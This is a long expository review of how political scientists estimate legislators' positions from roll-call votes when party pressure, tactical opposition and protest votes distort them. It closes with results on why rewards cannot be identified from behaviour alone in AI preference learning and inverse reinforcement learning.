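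The choice of votes in the first stage matters more. In the replication, which covered five Houses between 1957 and 1998, 45% of close votes showed a party effect in the expected direction when the ideal points came from lopsided votes, compared with 9% when they came from all votes. For the same members and votes in the 105th House (1997–98), the figures were 77% and zero.

The 77% may be too high because the method produces spurious party effects, but the zero may also be too low. If leaders press their members on most close votes, ideal points estimated from all votes will already include that pressure, and the party term will have little left to explain.

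### A separate cutpoint for each party

McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal preferred a different test, which gives each party its own cutpoint on every vote. If Democratic leaders pull their members left, some Democrats who would otherwise have voted with the right will vote with the left, and the Democratic cutpoint will move to the right of the Republican one. The analyst then counts how many more choices two cutpoints classify correctly than one does. A second cutpoint always helps a little by chance, but in the appendix's simulations without party pressure it never improved classification by more than 0.36%.

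Cox and Poole report an earlier conclusion that parties strongly affect where members' ideal points lie but have little further effect once those positions are fixed. Snyder and Groseclose objected that counting correctly classified votes severely understates party influence. Parties could decide a lot of legislation while improving classification only slightly, because close outcomes depend on few votes. In a House of 435, ten switched votes can turn a 213–222 defeat into a 223–212 victory. Explaining those ten votes improves classification by only 2.3 percentage points on that roll call, and by about 0.6 points overall if leaders switch ten votes on one roll call in four.

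Cox and Poole also pointed out that the test can detect pressure only when it varies. If both parties push all their members equally hard on every vote, the Democrats' estimated ideal points will move left, the Republicans' will move right, and a single cutpoint will fit the votes almost as well as two. For the same reason, on votes with unusually little pressure the cutpoints should come out in the "wrong" order, with the Democrats' to the left. McCarty and his co-authors had counted such cases against the party theory, but Cox and Poole saw them as further evidence that pressure varies.

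Members who change party can reveal constant party pressure, because their whips change while the person and the district stay the same. McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal found large changes in how such members voted, as did two other studies that Cox and Poole cite. This is the best evidence for the view of McCarty's team that party works mainly by moving a member's whole position. But a member may have switched because her own views had changed, as McCarty's team noted and Clinton and colleagues later pointed out. In that case both her preference x and the party pressure p change, and her votes show only their sum.

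### A coefficient that can move the wrong way

Even a perfectly estimated party effect would not show whether the majority party gets its way, which matters for theories of Congress. Krehbiel argued in 2003 that Snyder and Groseclose's method could not distinguish the majority's influence from the minority's. Groseclose and Snyder agreed with his major points in *Interpreting the Coefficient of Party Influence* (2003).

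The coefficient measures how far the two parties together push their members apart, so it does not isolate the majority's advantage. Suppose the Democrats have the majority and press their members with a force of 3, while the Republicans press theirs with a force of 1. The coefficient is then 4, and the Democrats' advantage is 2. If the Republicans raise their force to 3, the coefficient rises to 6 while the Democrats' advantage falls to zero. Someone who took the coefficient as a measure of majority power would wrongly conclude that this power had grown by half.

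The coefficient can also fall when the majority becomes stronger. Cox and Poole's accounting includes pressure across party lines, such as Democratic leaders winning over Republicans. If we start again from 3 and 1, and the Democrats also pull Republicans towards their side with a force of 2, the majority gains influence, but the two parties vote more alike and the coefficient drops from 4 to 2.

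Groseclose and Snyder proposed an extra assumption that would let their method distinguish the two parties' influence. Krehbiel (2003), in *Asymmetry in Party Influence*, praised the idea but thought the revised method probably overstated majority influence, and that the difference it found was weak against a baseline model. He had also suggested that the parties' efforts might cancel out, leaving each result as it would have been without any pressure. Cox and Poole doubted this, because the majority has more resources and gets more attention from political donors, but they accepted that their own test could not rule it out.

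### Where party pressure varies

That test uses the gap between the share of Democrats and the share of Republicans voting Yea. Cox and Poole calculated how big the gap should be from the members' ideal points and the vote's cutpoint, then checked whether the actual gap was surprisingly large or small. If pressure never varied, about 5% of votes would have a surprisingly large or small gap. They found more than 5% in all but one of the 61 Houses from 1877 to 1999. In the 95th House, 31% of the votes they tested had a surprisingly large gap and 29% had a surprisingly small one.

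Around 1900, Speakers controlled the House so firmly that historians call the period "czar rule". Yet those Houses show no evidence of party voting by Cox and Poole's stricter standard. Cox and Poole expected this because their test relies on contrast and can't detect pressure that is always high. They say the British House of Commons would produce the same result. A low score could therefore mean either that parties were weak or that they were in complete control.

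The test is more useful for comparing kinds of vote. Theories of party government predict more pressure on procedure, which controls what reaches the floor, than on ordinary legislation. Cox and Poole found this pattern in House votes from 1973 to 1999. Compared with votes on the substance of a bill, the shift was about 15 members on votes on the rules for debate and roughly 20 to 40 on votes on organising the House. With two policy dimensions instead of one, the shift on procedural and organisational votes shrank to between 4 and 12 members, so much of the apparent pressure may have been disagreement that a single left–right line could not represent. There was almost no difference between the kinds of vote from 1953 to 1960, before reforms gave the majority party more control over procedure.

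Cox and Poole attribute the extra partisanship on procedural votes to pressure from leaders. Another possibility is that constituents seldom follow these votes, which would leave members free to side with a party they already agree with. Denzau, Riker and Shepsle's explanation of the Powell amendment relied on the same point about constituents. If this is why procedural votes are more partisan, members are under pressure from constituents on ordinary votes rather than from leaders on procedural ones.

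### Putting party into the voting model

Clinton and colleagues avoided the two-stage procedure by adding a party term to the voting equation itself. The difference between a senator's utility from Yea and from Nay becomes

βx − α + δD + noise

where D is 1 for Democrats and 0 for Republicans, and δ is the net push that party gives on that vote. The software estimates ideal points, votes and party terms together. Close votes therefore help to place the moderates, as McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal wanted, and uncertainty about any one quantity carries over to the others. The noise follows a logistic curve, so the straight line and its false positives are gone too.

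The model still requires a set of votes assumed to be free of party pressure, and Clinton and colleagues, like Snyder and Groseclose, used lopsided votes. For the 105th Senate (1997–98), they set δ to zero on the 257 lopsided votes and estimated it on the 277 close ones. It differed significantly from zero on 93 of the close votes (34%), compared with about 14 expected by chance.

The effects were large, with the smallest significant values of δ around 2. If the two parties push equally hard in opposite directions, a δ of 2 gives an undecided moderate Democrat a 73% chance of voting Yea and an undecided moderate Republican a 27% chance. Values around 4 were more common, and would change those chances to 88% and 12%. On a perfect party-line vote, however, the data are consistent with infinite pressure, and the estimate stays finite only because Clinton and colleagues assumed beforehand that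 enormous values were unlikely. The party terms were largest on votes at or near a party-line split, so their exact size depends partly on that assumption.

Adding the party term also substantially narrowed the average gap between the parties' estimated ideal points, though the gap remained large. In the standard model, no Democrat in that Senate was to the right of any Republican. With the term included, John Breaux, the most conservative Democrat, had about the same ideal point as Arlen Specter and James Jeffords, the most liberal Republicans.

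The estimated overlap between the parties depends on the lopsided votes, where δ is zero, because the model estimates the distance between the parties mainly from those votes. On a close vote, the model can attribute any general difference between Democrats and Republicans to δ, so close votes mostly show how members compare with others in their own party. If leaders also press members on lopsided votes, the real gap in preferences is smaller than the model estimates. If close votes concern the issues on which the parties truly disagree, the model has counted some sincere disagreement as pressure.

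There is evidence that parties influence some lopsided votes too. Minozzi and Volden (2013), in *Who Heeds the Call of the Party in Congress?*, began with the same division into close and lopsided votes and estimated ideal points from the lopsided ones. They then used a logistic model to test every vote for a party effect and reclassified it as "party-influenced" or "party-free". They re-estimated the ideal points from the party-free votes and repeated the cycle until the classifications stopped changing. For the House from 1973 to 2006, this method classified 66% of the close votes and 31% of the lopsided ones as party-influenced.

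Minozzi and Volden also find that the members who moved most towards their party on party-influenced votes were those at the ideological extremes, not the wavering moderates whom whips are usually thought to work on. In the 107th House (2001–02), for example, a Democrat one standard deviation more liberal than a colleague sided with the party almost 12 percentage points more often on those votes, after allowing for how often each did so on the other votes. Minozzi and Volden attribute this to members answering a call to stand together, which is easiest for those who already agree with the party. If so, a single δ for all Democrats will understate the push on liberals and overstate it on moderates.

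But it is hard to tell whether a party's core members are answering a call or care more about certain issues. Minozzi and Volden compared the votes they classified as party-influenced with votes on which party whips are known to have counted their members' support, and found no significant relationship. They suggest that party calls go well beyond the few close votes that need a count. The result would also be expected if leaders had little to do with some of the votes classified as party-influenced. Clinton and colleagues call δ in their own model a "party-specific inducement" because lobbyists and activists can also put pressure on one party and not the other.

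### Jeffords and Daschle

Clinton and colleagues studied Senator Jeffords, who left the Republicans in 2001. They applied the standard model to 148 votes from before the switch and 349 from after it, and found that he had become more liberal by more than the margin of error. But when they ranked senators from left to right, six others had moved further, and the probability that Jeffords had moved the most was just 1%, compared with 79% for Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader.

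The case is a poor test of the effect of changing party, because the switch also changed which party controlled the Senate and therefore what the Senate voted on. The model cannot distinguish a more liberal agenda from all senators moving equally to the right, so Clinton and colleagues could measure only how senators moved relative to one another. They also warned against drawing broad conclusions from one Congress.

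Daschle's apparent move towards the centre may be partly procedural, because majority leaders sometimes vote against their own side on a failing motion so that they can revive it later. Trent Lott's move away from the centre fits this explanation, since he lost the majority leader's job and no longer had that reason to vote against his party. Re-estimating both men's positions without those votes would show how much of the change was real, which the published rankings do not show.

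### What the dispute settled

The estimates of how often party matters on close votes did not converge:

| Source | Chamber | Votes that fix the ideal points | Close votes with a party effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Monte Carlo Analysis of the Snyder-Groseclose Approach* | five Houses, 1957–98 | lopsided | 45% |
| *Monte Carlo Analysis of the Snyder-Groseclose Approach* | the same five | all | 9% |
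| Cox and Poole | House, 1977–78 | lopsided | 28% |
| Clinton and colleagues | Senate, 1997–98 | all, with a party term | 34% |
| Minozzi and Volden | House, 1973–2006 | those sorted as party-free | 66% |

The rows cover different years and use different significance levels, so some spread is expected. These factors don't explain the difference between the first two rows.

The dispute did settle some narrower questions. The linear second stage is unsound when the parties barely overlap, which is why Minozzi and Volden adopted a logistic model. The simplest form of Krehbiel's challenge, that party adds nothing once a member's position is known, is hard to defend. Cox and Poole's test is conservative, because any constant pressure makes an effect harder to detect, and it still found that party voting varies more than fixed positions allow. Krehbiel was right, though, that a party coefficient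 does not show which party is winning or whether the pressure changed any results.

The average level of party pressure remains unknown, so the distance between the parties' underlying preferences is unknown too. To work out how Breaux would have voted without a party, a researcher must first decide which votes his party did not pressure him on. Minozzi and Volden's results suggest that a lopsided margin does not reliably identify those votes.

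## Modelling tactical votes where the sincere model fails

The dispute over party pressure in the US Congress is mostly about how far apart members really are, but in the British House of Commons standard methods do not even get the order of members right. In *UK OC OK?*, Spirling and McLean (2006) examined Optimal Classification, which places members and cutpoints to misclassify as few votes as possible. They found that it produced misleading rankings of MPs and traced the problem to strategic voting between government and opposition. Failures like this are the main argument for including strategy in the statistical model.

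### Why left-wing rebels look like moderates

Spirling and Quinn (2009), in *Identifying Intra-Party Voting Blocs in the UK House of Commons*, illustrate the problem with five MPs from 1997–2001, when Tony Blair's Labour Party was in government. Jeremy Corbyn and Dennis Skinner were left-wing Labour rebels. John Prescott was Blair's deputy, Giles Radice was a loyal Labour moderniser, and William Hague led the Conservative opposition. That is also their accepted order from left to right, but three standard methods disagree with it:

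| Method (lower means further left) | Corbyn | Skinner | Prescott | Radice | Hague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Classification, rank | 419 | 399 | 304 | 8.5 | 535.5 |
| NOMINATE | −0.56 | −0.60 | −0.85 | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| Clinton and colleagues' model | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.15 |

All three put Hague on the right, but they put Corbyn closer to him than any of the other Labour MPs.

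An example with made-up positions for the five shows why. The government proposes two bills. One cuts benefits, moving policy from −0.5 to −0.1, so its cutpoint is −0.3. The other raises spending, moving policy from 0.5 to −0.1, so its cutpoint is 0.2.

| | Corbyn (−0.8) | Skinner (−0.6) | Prescott (−0.2) | Radice (0) | Hague (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere vote on the benefit cut | No | No | Aye | Aye | Aye |
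| Sincere vote on the spending rise | Aye | Aye | Aye | Aye | No |
| Actual vote on both | No | No | Aye | Aye | No |

On the benefit cut, Hague prefers the bill but votes against it to defeat the government. On the spending rise, Corbyn and Skinner prefer the bill but vote against it because it does not go far enough. Both bills produce the same recorded votes, with Noes at both ends and Ayes in the middle. No single cutpoint can separate these, so the software moves Corbyn and Skinner next to Hague, which explains both votes perfectly. This misplaces Corbyn and Skinner even though only Hague votes strategically on the benefit cut.

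A few such votes can make the sincere model fail. *Ideology, Grandstanding, and Strategic Party Disloyalty in British Parliament* (Slapin, Kirkland and colleagues, 2017) reports that the most rebellious Labour MP rebelled in 71 of that parliament's 1,245 recorded votes. That is less than 6%, but nearly everyone else in the party voted with the government nearly all the time.

Lei and Rodriguez (2026) note that adding dimensions often fails to fix the poor fit and makes the results harder to interpret. Spirling and Quinn instead sorted 424 Labour MPs into blocs with similar voting records, without placing them on a line. They found an 88% probability that there were 11 or 12 blocs. Their method separated Corbyn's bloc of left-wing rebels from MPs who had rebelled to defend shooting or fox hunting, which a simple count of rebellions would not do. But the blocs are not ordered from left to right,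 so the method cannot estimate how far an MP's preferred policy is from the government's.

### A separate term for tactics

Bräuninger, Müller and Stecker (2016), in *Modeling Preferences Using Roll Call Votes in Parliamentary Systems*, keep the spatial model but give legislators a tactical motive as well as a policy one. The balance between the two depends on who proposed the motion and what kind of motion it is. In the notation used earlier, a simple version of the idea is

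P(Aye) = Φ(βx − α + t)

where t is positive for government MPs on a government bill and negative for opposition MPs.

Suppose that t is 3 for Labour and −3 for the Conservatives, and that Hague likes the benefit cut enough to make βx − α equal to 1. He votes Aye with probability Φ(−2), or about 0.02. He would probably have voted No even if he had liked the bill much more, so we learn little about his position from his vote. Corbyn's No is much more informative, because he cast it despite a push of 3 towards Aye and so probably disliked the bill a lot.

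Bräuninger and his co-authors applied their model to 2,174 votes in German state legislatures and 3,295 in the House of Commons. They found that tactical incentives can matter more than policy, and that the weight of these incentives varies with the motion's importance. Bills from individual backbenchers may reverse the usual incentives. Moderate parties rejected virtually everything that anti-system parties proposed, regardless of content, so those votes were useless for estimating positions.

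Like Clinton and colleagues' party term, the tactical term leaves the distance between the two sides to be estimated from votes where tactics matter less. A term that is the same for every government MP would also not capture the pattern that Slapin and his co-authors found. Philip Hollobone, a right-wing Conservative, voted against his party on 4.3% of votes in opposition and 19.9% in government, even though its bills were by then mostly moving policy in his direction. Slapin and his co-authors argue that an opposition MP who rebels seems to be helping the government, whereas a government MP can rebel and say that a bill does not go far enough. The rebellion does not affect policy if the bill is going to pass anyway.

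They tested this on the same MPs before and after the changes of government in 1997 and 2010. Members of ideologically extreme groups, such as Labour's Socialist Campaign Group, rebelled about 2.5 times as often when their party was in government. Other MPs' rebellion rates changed little. Because the comparison follows individuals, a governing party's larger membership and wider range of views cannot explain the increase.

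Rebels also drew attention to their dissent by speaking far more when they rebelled than when they did not. In 2005–15, the most rebellious quarter of Labour MPs devoted just under 5% of their speeches in opposition, and nearly 15% in government, to debates in which they voted against their party. Some or perhaps all of that increase reflects their rebelling more often. But Labour MPs as a whole rebelled on only about 0.7% of votes, so even this quarter cannot have averaged much more than 2.6%, well below either share of speeches.

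Some rebellions were sincere. During Blair's first term, the probability that a Labour MP would rebel over welfare rose from about 14% in constituencies with few benefit claimants to about 25% in those with many. An analyst who assumed that every rebellion was for show would lose some of the best evidence about what these MPs and their voters wanted.

### Bills that both ends oppose

A problem similar to Corbyn's arises in the United States with "the Squad", a group of left-wing Democrats in the House of Representatives that includes Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. NOMINATE ranked Ocasio-Cortez as more conservative than 69% of House Democrats in 2019–20. In *$\ell_0$-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025) attribute this ranking to protest votes. In November 2021, for example, all six members of the Squad joined conservative Republicans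 in opposing an infrastructure bill. The Squad wanted to keep its leverage over the Build Back Better Act, a broader package of progressive policies.

In *Ends Against the Middle*, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023) deal with such votes by changing the curve that connects a member's position to her vote. Their example is a survey that asks whether people are content with current enforcement of immigration law. Some disagree because they want more enforcement and others because they want less. The model starts with four possible answers, agreeing or disagreeing from either side, then combines them into the two the analyst observes.

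For a Yea or Nay vote, their equation simplifies to

P(Yea) = K cosh(ad/2) / [K cosh(ad/2) + cosh(3ad/2)]

Here d is the member's distance from the bill's centre, a sets how quickly support falls with distance, and K sets how strong support is at the centre. The function cosh has the same value at equal distances to the left and right. If a is 2 and K is 7.4, a member at the centre votes Yea with probability 0.88. The probability is 0.53 one unit away on either side and 0.12 two units away.

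The new model needs only one more parameter per vote than the standard model. If the centre of the hump is far beyond the last member, only one side of the hump matters, and that side looks much like the usual S-shaped curve. The new model therefore gives almost the same estimates as the old one when the two ends do not vote together. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery found that it fitted survey answers, US Supreme Court decisions and votes in the House of 2019–20 better than the old model did, and agreed better with what observers knew about the people involved.

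The model is harder to estimate, because a Nay may now come from either extreme. The software can settle on a solution that puts someone at the wrong end, so Duck-Mayr and Montgomery had to develop a new search method. The model also assumes that support falls away equally on both sides. That suits a survey question about the status quo better than a party-line bill that almost every Republican opposes and a handful of left-wing Democrats reject in protest.

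### Setting protest votes aside

Another approach keeps the curve unchanged and looks for individual votes that do not fit it. *Where is the Squad?* (2025) introduces a Bayesian method that detects suspected protest votes and masks them to reduce their effect on the estimated positions. The paper reports that this corrects the bias in simulations and addresses it in real voting records.

Seo and his co-authors developed a faster method with a similar effect. They allow each vote its own shift, γ:

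P(Yea) = Φ(βx − α + γ)

With a free shift for every vote, the model could explain anything, so the method imposes a fixed penalty on each nonzero shift, based on how common the analyst expects strategic votes to be. If she expects one in a hundred, the software begins by flagging votes to which it would otherwise assign a probability below about 0.3%. Once a vote is flagged, its shift accounts for whatever the member's position does not explain, and the vote has almost no further influence on that position.

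They tested the method on a simulated House with 395 members and 1,455 votes, in which four left-wing Democrats cast protest votes. With 80 protest votes each, the ordinary method placed all four more than 0.6 too far to the right. The new method was never off by more than 0.2. A version that made the penalty proportional to the size of the shift did about as badly as the ordinary method, so a small change in how the analyst models protest voting can undo the correction.

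In the real House of 2019–20, Ocasio-Cortez moved from the 48th percentile, counting from the left, to the 3rd. In the next House, all six members of the Squad moved into the leftmost 2%. These positions fit their politics much better. But Thomas Massie, a libertarian-leaning Republican, also moved, from the 76th percentile to the 99th. The method flags votes because they are surprising, so it may have flagged some votes he cast sincerely, based on views that do not fit on a left–right line.

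Seo and his co-authors prove that the shifts do not make the positions ambiguous as long as fewer than half the members ever cast a strategic vote and fewer than half the bills attract one. Those conditions are plausible for the US House if protest is the only kind of strategy, but not for the House of Commons, where the opposition tries to defeat the government on most bills. The guarantee does not hold there, and the software could treat the opposition's tactical votes as normal and flag the sincere votes as exceptions.

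### Using the order of votes

None of these models uses the order in which votes took place, so shuffling the votes would not change the estimates from standard software. *Agenda Constrained Legislator Ideal Points and the Spatial Voting Model* (Clinton and Meirowitz, 2001) shows why order matters with a debate from the first US Congress about the interest rate on Revolutionary War debt. Suppose the existing rate is 6% and members vote first on 3%, then on 4%. A vote for 4% is a vote to raise the rate if the 3% proposal passed, and a vote to lower it if that proposal failed.

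Clinton and Meirowitz instead set the Nay position on each vote equal to the last proposal that passed. They prove that this constraint generally changes members' estimated ideal points, and that if the estimates with and without it both converge as the data grow, they generally converge to different values. So if the estimates that respect the agenda approach the truth, the ordinary ones generally will not, however many votes the analyst collects. The proof assumes sincere voting, so ignoring the agenda can cause lasting errors even when nobody votes strategically.

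The size of those errors depends on what the analyst wants to know. In the first House, the two methods' ideal points correlated at 0.97, although some pairs of members who looked far apart under one method overlapped under the other. The cutpoints correlated at only 0.25. Using the agenda also let Clinton and Meirowitz estimate the proposals' positions, but for about half of the successful proposals, the margin of error covered the whole range of members' positions.

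In later work, they tested for foresight by checking whether a vote's Yea position matches the final outcome that a Yea would lead to. They applied the test to the Compromise of 1790, a supposed bargain in which the capital went to the Potomac in exchange for the federal government taking over the states' war debts. If House members knew about the deal, a vote for the capital was a vote for the whole package, so the Yea positions on four key votes should coincide. The estimates did not support this. But the test concerns what members in general expected, so it does not rule out a private deal that changed a few votes.

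This approach is laborious because the analyst has to build a separate model for every agenda. To test the Powell amendment, Clinton and Meirowitz had to assume that members' preferences stayed fixed across three Congresses and that three defeats of school aid left the same policy in place. Those assumptions are reasonable for one well-documented episode, but nobody could make them routinely for thousands of votes.

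### Choosing which votes to record

Many parliaments record how each member voted only if somebody requests it. If party leaders request it mainly when their own members agree, the party will look more united than it is. None of the models above would correct this, because the votes that would reveal the disagreement are missing from the record.

*Strategic roll call vote requests* (Chiou, Hug and Høyland, 2018) models how party groups in the European Parliament decide whether to request a recorded vote. Any group can demand one and no other group can prevent it, so a request makes a difference only if nobody else makes one. If two other groups each ask independently with probability 0.4, the chance that neither asks is 0.36, and a third group's expected gain from asking is only 0.36 times the value it puts on having a record. A group that badly wants a recorded vote may therefore leave the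 request to someone else.

In simulations with three groups playing this game, an ordinary logistic model underestimated the influences on their decisions by 29–42%. With four groups, it underestimated them by more than 50%. Chiou and his co-authors also reanalysed an earlier study of 6,001 real votes. Its main results held when they assumed that every group responded to circumstances in the same way. When they let the groups differ, some effects had opposite directions in the ordinary and strategic models. They drew no firm conclusions about why groups ask for recorded votes, partly because they doubted the original study's measures of its main variables.

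### Strategic voters who still back their favourite

In mass elections, strategic voting usually means abandoning a favourite who cannot win. Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, point out that this definition leaves out some strategic voters. A strategic voter considers when her vote could decide the result, so if her favourite is one of the two leading candidates, she votes the same way a sincere voter would.

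"Inferring Strategic Voting" uses Japanese general-election data to estimate that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters were strategic. Only between 1.4% and 4.2% of those strategic voters chose someone other than their favourite. A model that assumes sincere voting would therefore infer the wrong favourite for at most about 4% of all voters.

Ballots that look sincere can still reveal strategic voters because expectations differ from place to place. In Kawai and Watanabe's 2009 draft, the method assumes only that nobody votes for the candidate they like least, since that could never help them. Two districts with similar voters may still settle on different pairs of leading candidates. Only strategic voters respond to that difference, so variation in results beyond what preferences can explain indicates how many of them there are. The estimates are ranges because one set of preferences can lead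 to several outcomes. They are also sensitive to the details of the analysis. The 2010 draft put the share of strategic voters between 75.3% and 80.3%, a much narrower range than the published one.

These results give some support to the sincere model, because few votes were misleading. But they also suggest that the small number depends on the circumstances. If more races had a popular candidate with no chance of winning, many more of the same voters might desert their favourites. Similarly, a labeller who would exaggerate whenever it helped her will look honest as long as the system already gives her what she wants.

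### When the assumed strategy is wrong

Each of these models assumes that the analyst knows what form the strategy takes, and the same vote can support opposite conclusions under different assumptions. In the standard model, Ocasio-Cortez's vote against the infrastructure bill is evidence that she is on the right, because most of the other Nays came from Republicans. In Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's model, it is evidence that she is far from the bill on one side or the other. If Seo and his co-authors' method flags the vote, it provides almost no evidence of her position. An analyst who followed the agenda might decide that a Nay meant keeping up the pressure for Build Back Better. The Nay position would then be to the left of the bill, and her vote would be evidence that she is on the left.

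Chiou and his co-authors measured the error from assuming strategy where there is none by applying their strategic model to simulated groups that ignored one another. The estimated influences were wrong by up to 24% with three groups and up to 38% with four. These errors were large, though smaller than those from missing real strategy in these simulations. The strategic model also gave consistently wrong estimates of how often the groups would ask for a record if nothing else affected their decision.

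The case for modelling strategy is strongest where the standard model clearly fails and the analyst knows the rules, the party instructions and who proposed each bill, as in the House of Commons. It is weaker where the main evidence of strategy is that a vote was surprising. Even the successes rely on knowledge from outside the voting record, since researchers could tell that the model had misplaced Corbyn and Ocasio-Cortez only because both were already famous for their views. For less familiar MPs, Slapin and his co-authors estimated ideology by comparing their speeches about welfare with speeches by known factions of each party. This avoids using votes to explain votes, but speeches can be strategic too, because MPs choose their words with an audience in mind.

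## The view that behaviour alone cannot separate values from strategy

On one view, analysts always need outside knowledge of the kind that exposed the errors about Corbyn and Ocasio-Cortez. A person's behaviour depends on what she wants and on how she turns those wants into choices. Many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour, so no amount of behaviour is enough to identify the right one.

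This is a problem of identification, the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. Misspecification is often easier to spot, because a wrong model of choice may fit the data badly. But if two accounts assign the same probability to every vote, the voting record cannot distinguish between them.

### Two accounts of the same votes

The voting model with a party term makes the problem exact. In Clinton and colleagues' version, a senator's vote depends on βx − α + δD plus noise, where D marks Democrats. Take any set of estimates, add c to every Democrat's ideal point, and subtract cβ from the party term δ on every vote. For a Democrat, the result is

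β(x + c) − α + (δ − cβ) = βx − α + δ

The two changes cancel. Nothing has changed for Republicans, because their D is zero. Every predicted vote therefore stays the same.

Suppose one account places a Democrat at −0.5 and includes no party pressure. Setting c to 0.5 produces a second account, in which she is at 0 and her party pushes her:

| Vote | β | α | At −0.5, no pressure | At 0, with pressure of −0.5β | Probability of Yea |
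|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative proposal | 4 | 0 | −2 − 0 + 0 = −2 | 0 − 0 − 2 = −2 | 0.12 |
| Liberal proposal | −2 | 0.4 | 1 − 0.4 + 0 = 0.6 | 0 − 0.4 + 1 = 0.6 | 0.65 |

A legislator with a liberal voting record could be either a liberal who votes as she pleases or a centrist whose party pushes her left on every vote, and hardest on the votes that most sharply divide left from right. The second account is plausible, because a competent whip might well work that way.

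Fixing Kennedy at −1 and Helms at +1 does not remove the ambiguity. Moving the Democrats by 0.5 puts Kennedy at −0.5, but the analyst can stretch the line until Kennedy is back at −1 and adjust each vote's β and α to match. After the stretch, a Democrat who started at −0.2 is at about 0.07, and a Republican who started at 0.2 is at about −0.07. The two have swapped order, but the predicted votes are the same.

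In principle, a single anchor, such as one vote without party pressure, is enough to break the tie. If δ must be zero on that vote, then cβ must be zero there too, so c must be zero unless the vote has nothing to do with left and right.

An error in the anchors biases the other estimates. Suppose β is 4 on every vote, and leaders press Democrats with a force of −1 on the anchor votes, which the analyst assumes are free of pressure. The model then places all Democrats 0.25 too far left. On a close vote where the real pressure is −3, its estimate is −2. The analyst might notice the error if the pressure varied from one anchor to the next, but not if it were the same on all of them.

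Clinton and colleagues compare the problem to biased questions in educational tests. If one group scores higher than another, its members may know more, or cultural bias may have made the questions easier for them. When any question might be biased, no one can tell from the scores which explanation is right. Testers need some questions that they know to be fair, so they can use those to measure ability and check the others. Testers can also look for cultural content in a question, but the text of a bill does not show whether a whip contacted legislators about it, so political scientists have relied on the margin of victory instead.

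### Any values fit any behaviour

The voting model leaves only one number, c, undetermined because it assumes so much about how senators choose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an AI system that has to learn both people's rewards and how they choose, without such assumptions.

They call a person's way of choosing a "planner". It takes in a reward and produces behaviour, so it contains all of her skill, bias and tactics. They assume that the system already knows what she would do in every situation, so it has nothing more to learn from watching her. They then prove in one line that every possible reward is compatible with her behaviour, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces the same behaviour anyway.

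A system that acts on evidence from behaviour alone could do great harm. Building on earlier work by Everitt and others, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the system does, there is a reward function consistent with that evidence under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

The usual remedy in machine learning is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Some very short descriptions turn out to be absurd:

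| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| does what she does, whatever the reward | zero everywhere | she wants nothing |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | she wants to do exactly what she does |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | she fails at every step |

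Any planner and reward that explain a person's behaviour can also generate it, so describing them takes at least about as much code as describing the behaviour. The absurd explanations come close to this minimum because each needs only the behaviour itself plus a few extra lines. The true explanation probably needs much more code, because it has to record details such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

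Simplicity also fails to separate the true explanation from its exact opposite. Negating the reward and making the planner seek the lowest reward instead of the highest leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only about two minus signs to the program.

These arguments differ in strength. A contrived programming language could make the true explanation very short, so the results hold only for what Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable languages. They conjecture that the true explanation is complex, citing the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The argument about the reversed explanation does not depend on that conjecture, and the reversed explanation is the most dangerous because a system that adopted it would work against everything the person wanted.

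Their poker example shows how strategy can produce such a reversal without requiring a person to seek what she hates. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only with four tens. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the odds that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites, and both lead her to call.

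Watching Alice play other hands would help, especially one in which she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but add that anyone interpreting her play is already using many assumptions about what people are like. They call these "normative assumptions" and think humans must share them, since people often agree about what others want. They think an AI system will need some too. They also suggest looking at how Alice decides. If a program made her decisions, someone could read it to check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. With a human brain, they would first have to work out which activity represents the cards.

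### How wrong a model of choice can be

Developers usually assume that people are noisily rational, so the practical question is how accurate such assumptions have to be. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exact conditions for three standard rules: that people always choose optimally, follow the Boltzmann rule, or balance reward against keeping their actions unpredictable (maximal causal entropy).

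| Assumed rule | Errors that still leave the person's best course of action right | Errors that still leave her ranking of all courses of action right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann | any, if she takes the best action most often in every situation | a wrong reliability, λ |
| Maximal causal entropy | no simple condition | a wrong weight on unpredictability |

The Boltzmann rule is by far the most robust, and it tolerates some kinds of strategy. The labeller who exaggerated her preference for style A still chose her favourite most often, so a learner would rank her preferences correctly and overestimate only their strength. Skalse and Abate treat a reward multiplied by a positive number as the same reward, which is reasonable for one person. But a developer who averages several labellers' rewards also needs the strengths, because they determine whose preference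 wins.

Tactical voting violates the condition. In the killer-amendment example, the member at 0.8 usually voted against the version she preferred in order to save the bill. An analyst who assumes she voted sincerely is wrong about what her Yea leads to, which in IRL terms means having the wrong model of the environment. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three rules can guarantee that the learner identifies even the best course of action if it is wrong about the environment or about how heavily the person discounts the future.

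Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found no guarantee that the inferred reward will be close to the real one if the discount rate or the model of the environment is even slightly wrong. In 2022 they had expected small errors of this kind to do little damage. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all courses of action identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. With any such error, however small, they could not guarantee a distance below 0.5. At that distance, the inferred reward is almost unrelated to the real one.

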